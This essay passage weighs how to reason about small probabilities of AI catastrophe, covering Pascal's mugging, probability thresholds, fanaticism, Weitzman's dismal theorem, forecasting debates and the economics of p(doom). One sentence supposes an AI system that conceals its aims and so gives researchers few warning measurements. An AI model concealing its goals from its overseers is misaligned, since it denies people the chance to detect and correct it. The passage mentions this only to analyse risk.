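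*Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* (2025) discusses the economist Robin Hanson's reply that very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of 3^^^^3 others, so the chance of being one of them must shrink as fast as the number grows. This blocks the mugging, but it also means that no evidence a human brain could take in would be enough to convince anyone of such a claim. That problem doesn't arise when 8 billion lives are at stake. Even if a person started from odds of 1 to 8 billion against being able to affect the outcome, about 33 independent observations, each twice as likely if they could affect it as if they couldn't, would bring them to even odds.

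In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan offer another reason to refuse the mugger. For every mugger who might reward Pascal for giving up his wallet, some equally improbable being might reward him for keeping it. Pascal may ignore the mugger's offer as long as there are many such possible rewards for keeping the wallet. A sceptic about AI risk could similarly argue that safety research might cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. That could be true of particular projects, but the sceptic would need evidence about those projects, because the symmetry is much less obvious than in the mugger's case.

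### Where a mugging begins

In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), Kaj Sotala objected that people had begun to call any argument about low probabilities and huge stakes a Pascal's mugging. The argument for acting on a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe isn't one, because a 5% risk can be worth acting on even when the stakes aren't huge. If a dam had a 5% chance of bursting and killing all 1,000 people in the town below, the expected loss would be 50 lives, and officials would evacuate the town.

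If the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, the expected loss of life among people now alive is about eight. That might justify improving a dangerous road junction. To justify anything drastic, a person has to count everyone who might otherwise live in the future. If that could be 10^16 people, the expected loss becomes ten million lives. But then the case depends on a number that nobody can check and that its advocate can raise whenever the probability falls, as the mugger raised his offer. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* takes this reasoning to its conclusion. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint, and his argument relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act will affect it, rather than on magic.

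David Thorstad's figure of one in five million lies between these cases. If every catastrophe he had in mind killed everyone, it would mean about 1,600 expected deaths over several decades, roughly as many as die on Britain's roads in one year. That could justify some research but hardly an upheaval of the world economy.

People do take precautions against risks as small as Thorstad's. The chance of dying on a single short drive is well below one in a million, and most people still fasten their seat belts. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that they are right to, but denies that this justifies sacrificing any amount, however large, for a one-in-a-million chance of a vast benefit. Fastening a seat belt takes a few seconds, and the habit protects against the risk of dying in a crash over a lifetime of driving, which is about 1 in 100 in the United States.

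### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. He argues that people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, needlessly and almost certainly end up poor and close to death. Several writers have suggested how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. The table lists three thresholds from *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* and one that *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* attributes to Christian Tarsney. Tarsney argues only that people may ignore probabilities below his threshold, not that they must.

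| Proposed by | Ignore probabilities below |
|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 |
| Tarsney | about 1 in a billion |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion |

Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, set his line at the chance that a man of 56 would die within the day, since reasonable men of that age don't plan for it. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 is above all four lines, and so are all the percentage estimates people usually quote. Thorstad's figure is below the first two lines and above the other two.

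Any such cutoff treats nearly identical risks very differently. On Buffon's rule, a 1 in 9,999 chance of extinction counts as about 820,000 expected deaths, and a 1 in 10,001 chance counts as none. Scott Alexander has pointed out that people can also divide any risk into pieces too small to count. Suppose a million people could each lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Buffon and Condorcet would let each of them ignore the effect, and together they would miss the reduction of 0.1 percentage points in Gowers's calculation.

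*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains that the rule also depends on how finely a person describes the outcomes. An even chance of ten more happy years is well above any threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability far below the threshold, and a person who ignored them all would see no reason to accept the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a revised rule, under which a person ignores only the very best and very worst results, up to some small total probability, except to break ties. They think even this version has implausible consequences.

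Sotala proposes ignoring an event if a person can expect to meet it less than once in a lifetime of similar choices. That makes sense for lottery tickets and minor mishaps, but people want their expected number of ruinous events in a lifetime to be far below one.

### Every answer has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of these cases has an unwelcome result. They imagine a person on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1% with each new offer. Every trade looks excellent. After ten trades, the ticket is good for 10 billion years and has a 99% chance of working. After 50,000, it is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21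 of working, and the person dies that night.

A person can respond in three ways. They can accept every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. They can refuse one, which means no increase in the reward, however large, would make up for a tiny loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. Or they can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first, which gives up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

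Timidity can imply that a long series of improvements makes an option no better, even though it sounds like common sense. A timid theory might rate a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives at least as highly as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Suppose a rescue machine has a 10% chance of starting, and saves 1,000 people if it does. An engineer offers to raise that to 10,000, but in one of every hundred starts a fault would limit it to 999. This is plainly an improvement. The engineer then offers 100,000, with 998 in the faulty case, which is another improvement. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and saves nobody in the faulty case. The timid theory rates this machine no higher than the original.

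*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) concludes that a tiny chance of enough value can be better than the certainty of a modest amount. Wilkinson argues that people who deny this must turn down attractive trade-offs. They must also either rank lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or let minute differences in probability decide everything. They often have to rank options one way while already knowing they would rank them differently if they learned more. And their choices can depend on events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. If value has an upper limit, for example, and enough good things happened under the pharaohs, then the world is already close to the limit and saving a million people today adds almost nothing.

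Wilkinson's view has problems too. In one of Kosonen's examples, a charity has a 1 in 10^26 chance of saving 10^27 lives, and anyone who follows the arithmetic must let a person die to fund it. They will also pay for things they could have kept for free. Suppose a coin is flipped until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every flip. The game's expected value is infinite, but every actual prize is finite, so after winning they would pay $100 to exchange their prize for a new game. If they began with a slightly better version of the game, they would pay $50 beforehand to give up the right to exchange, even though they could decline the exchange for free.

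Kosonen calls the debate inconclusive. A risk of several per cent counts under all four thresholds in the table and under Wilkinson's view, so nobody has to settle the debate before deciding what to do about a risk that large. The debate matters much more to someone who puts the risk at one in a billion and still wants to make large sacrifices to reduce it.

### When the expected loss has no limit

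The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that an expected loss can be unlimited even outside thought experiments like Pascal's mugging. He was writing about climate change, but he named runaway computer systems among other risks that might deserve similar treatment.

His argument concerns how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger. If each doubling of the loss makes it a quarter as likely, each size of loss adds half as much to the expected loss as the size before, and the total is finite. If each doubling makes the loss only half as likely, every size adds the same amount, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when its extremes become rare this slowly.

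Weitzman showed that ignorance can produce such a tail. If outcomes follow a bell curve and people know its average and spread, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate both from four past observations, the chance rises to about 1 in 100, because those four might have been unusually close together. He combined this with a common assumption in economics, that the harm from losing a little more grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Together these imply that society should pay any price now for slightly more security in the worst case, a result he called the dismal theorem. Rather than recommend this, Weitzman concluded that analysts have to cap the loss somewhere, and that their answers depend heavily on the cap, which they have little basis for choosing.

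William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the harm has to grow without limit as consumption falls towards zero. If people believed the second condition, they would give up nearly everything to avoid tiny risks of ruin, and they don't. He added that people can learn and change course, so a terrible outcome requires several things to go wrong together, including policy.

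AI can't kill more people than exist, so an analyst who gives each life a finite value and leaves out future generations will get a finite estimate of the loss. Nordhaus's point about learning is harder to apply to AI. Researchers can measure the climate for decades before the worst happens, but they might get very few measurements from an AI system that concealed its aims.

### Whether caution can do without probabilities

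Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, doubts that forecasters can help with such risks. In a 2022 article, he and his colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" that uses "sports-like tournaments" where it should use the statistics of extremes. A forecaster can be right about a hundred ordinary questions and miss the one event that matters. Taleb has long argued that people shouldn't treat ruin as one more harm to weigh against benefits, because nobody recovers from it. Someone who takes a 1% risk of ruin a hundred times has a 63% chance of being ruined.

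Philip Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They note that the tournaments Taleb attacked deliberately used questions with between a 10% and a 90% chance of a yes answer. They also argue that Taleb himself needs probabilities, since he and his colleagues accept that some claims of risk are frivolous and want special caution only for systemic risks with fat tails. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers ask how improbable a worst-case story would have to be before Taleb's side dismissed it. The mathematics of fat tails doesn't set that threshold, and without one, anyone who can tell a frightening story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

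They seem right about this, but their own illustration shows that skill may help a very cautious person only a little. Suppose ten of 1,000 possible threats are real. The table applies the rates from their illustration, which they based roughly on tournament results.

| Share of real threats caught | False alarms from superforecasters | False alarms from ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 158 | 307 |
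| 84% | 495 | 663 |
| 99% | 891 | 950 |

People willing to miss half the real threats can avoid about half of the false alarms by listening to superforecasters, but anyone who wants to catch nearly every threat will raise the alarm about almost everything, whoever does the forecasting. The rates could be even worse for threats as rare as extinction.

### What precaution costs

False alarms matter because acting on them is expensive and sometimes deadly. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and electricity prices rose. The economist Matthew Neidell and his colleagues later estimated that the resulting drop in heating caused more deaths from cold than the accident itself.

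The reasoning behind Gowers's calculation can also count against delaying AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing it by a year would mean about six million more deaths. The delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused. This probably overstates the harm of waiting, because most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would kill children too. The assumption that AI will prevent that many deaths is also a guess, no better founded than most estimates of the danger.

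Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk would be worth taking for the sake of faster growth. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for all of humanity. AI would raise economic growth from 1.75% a year to 30%, but it might also kill everyone at once. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists express as a number, θ (theta). The value of consuming an amount C is:

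u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C. With future welfare discounted at 3% a year, the planner would accept these risks:

| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic. At any value above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, however rich people become, so further growth adds less and less to well-being, while extinction would still eliminate all of it.

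The 0.28% depends heavily on the assumed level of consumption today. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum people need to survive, and their results match their formulas only if people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A person who spends $47,000 a year would then need just one dollar a year to stay alive. At that level, life is already at 99.5% of the ceiling, so the planner has little to gain. If people consume 47 times the minimum, the same formulas give an acceptable risk of about 9%.

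Their estimate of what safety is worth depends less on this assumption. With θ at 1, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With the lower starting point, the share is still about 75%. The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing at 30% a year would return people to their present standard of living within about seven years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. But their estimate is for removing the risk completely, which nobody yet knows how to do.
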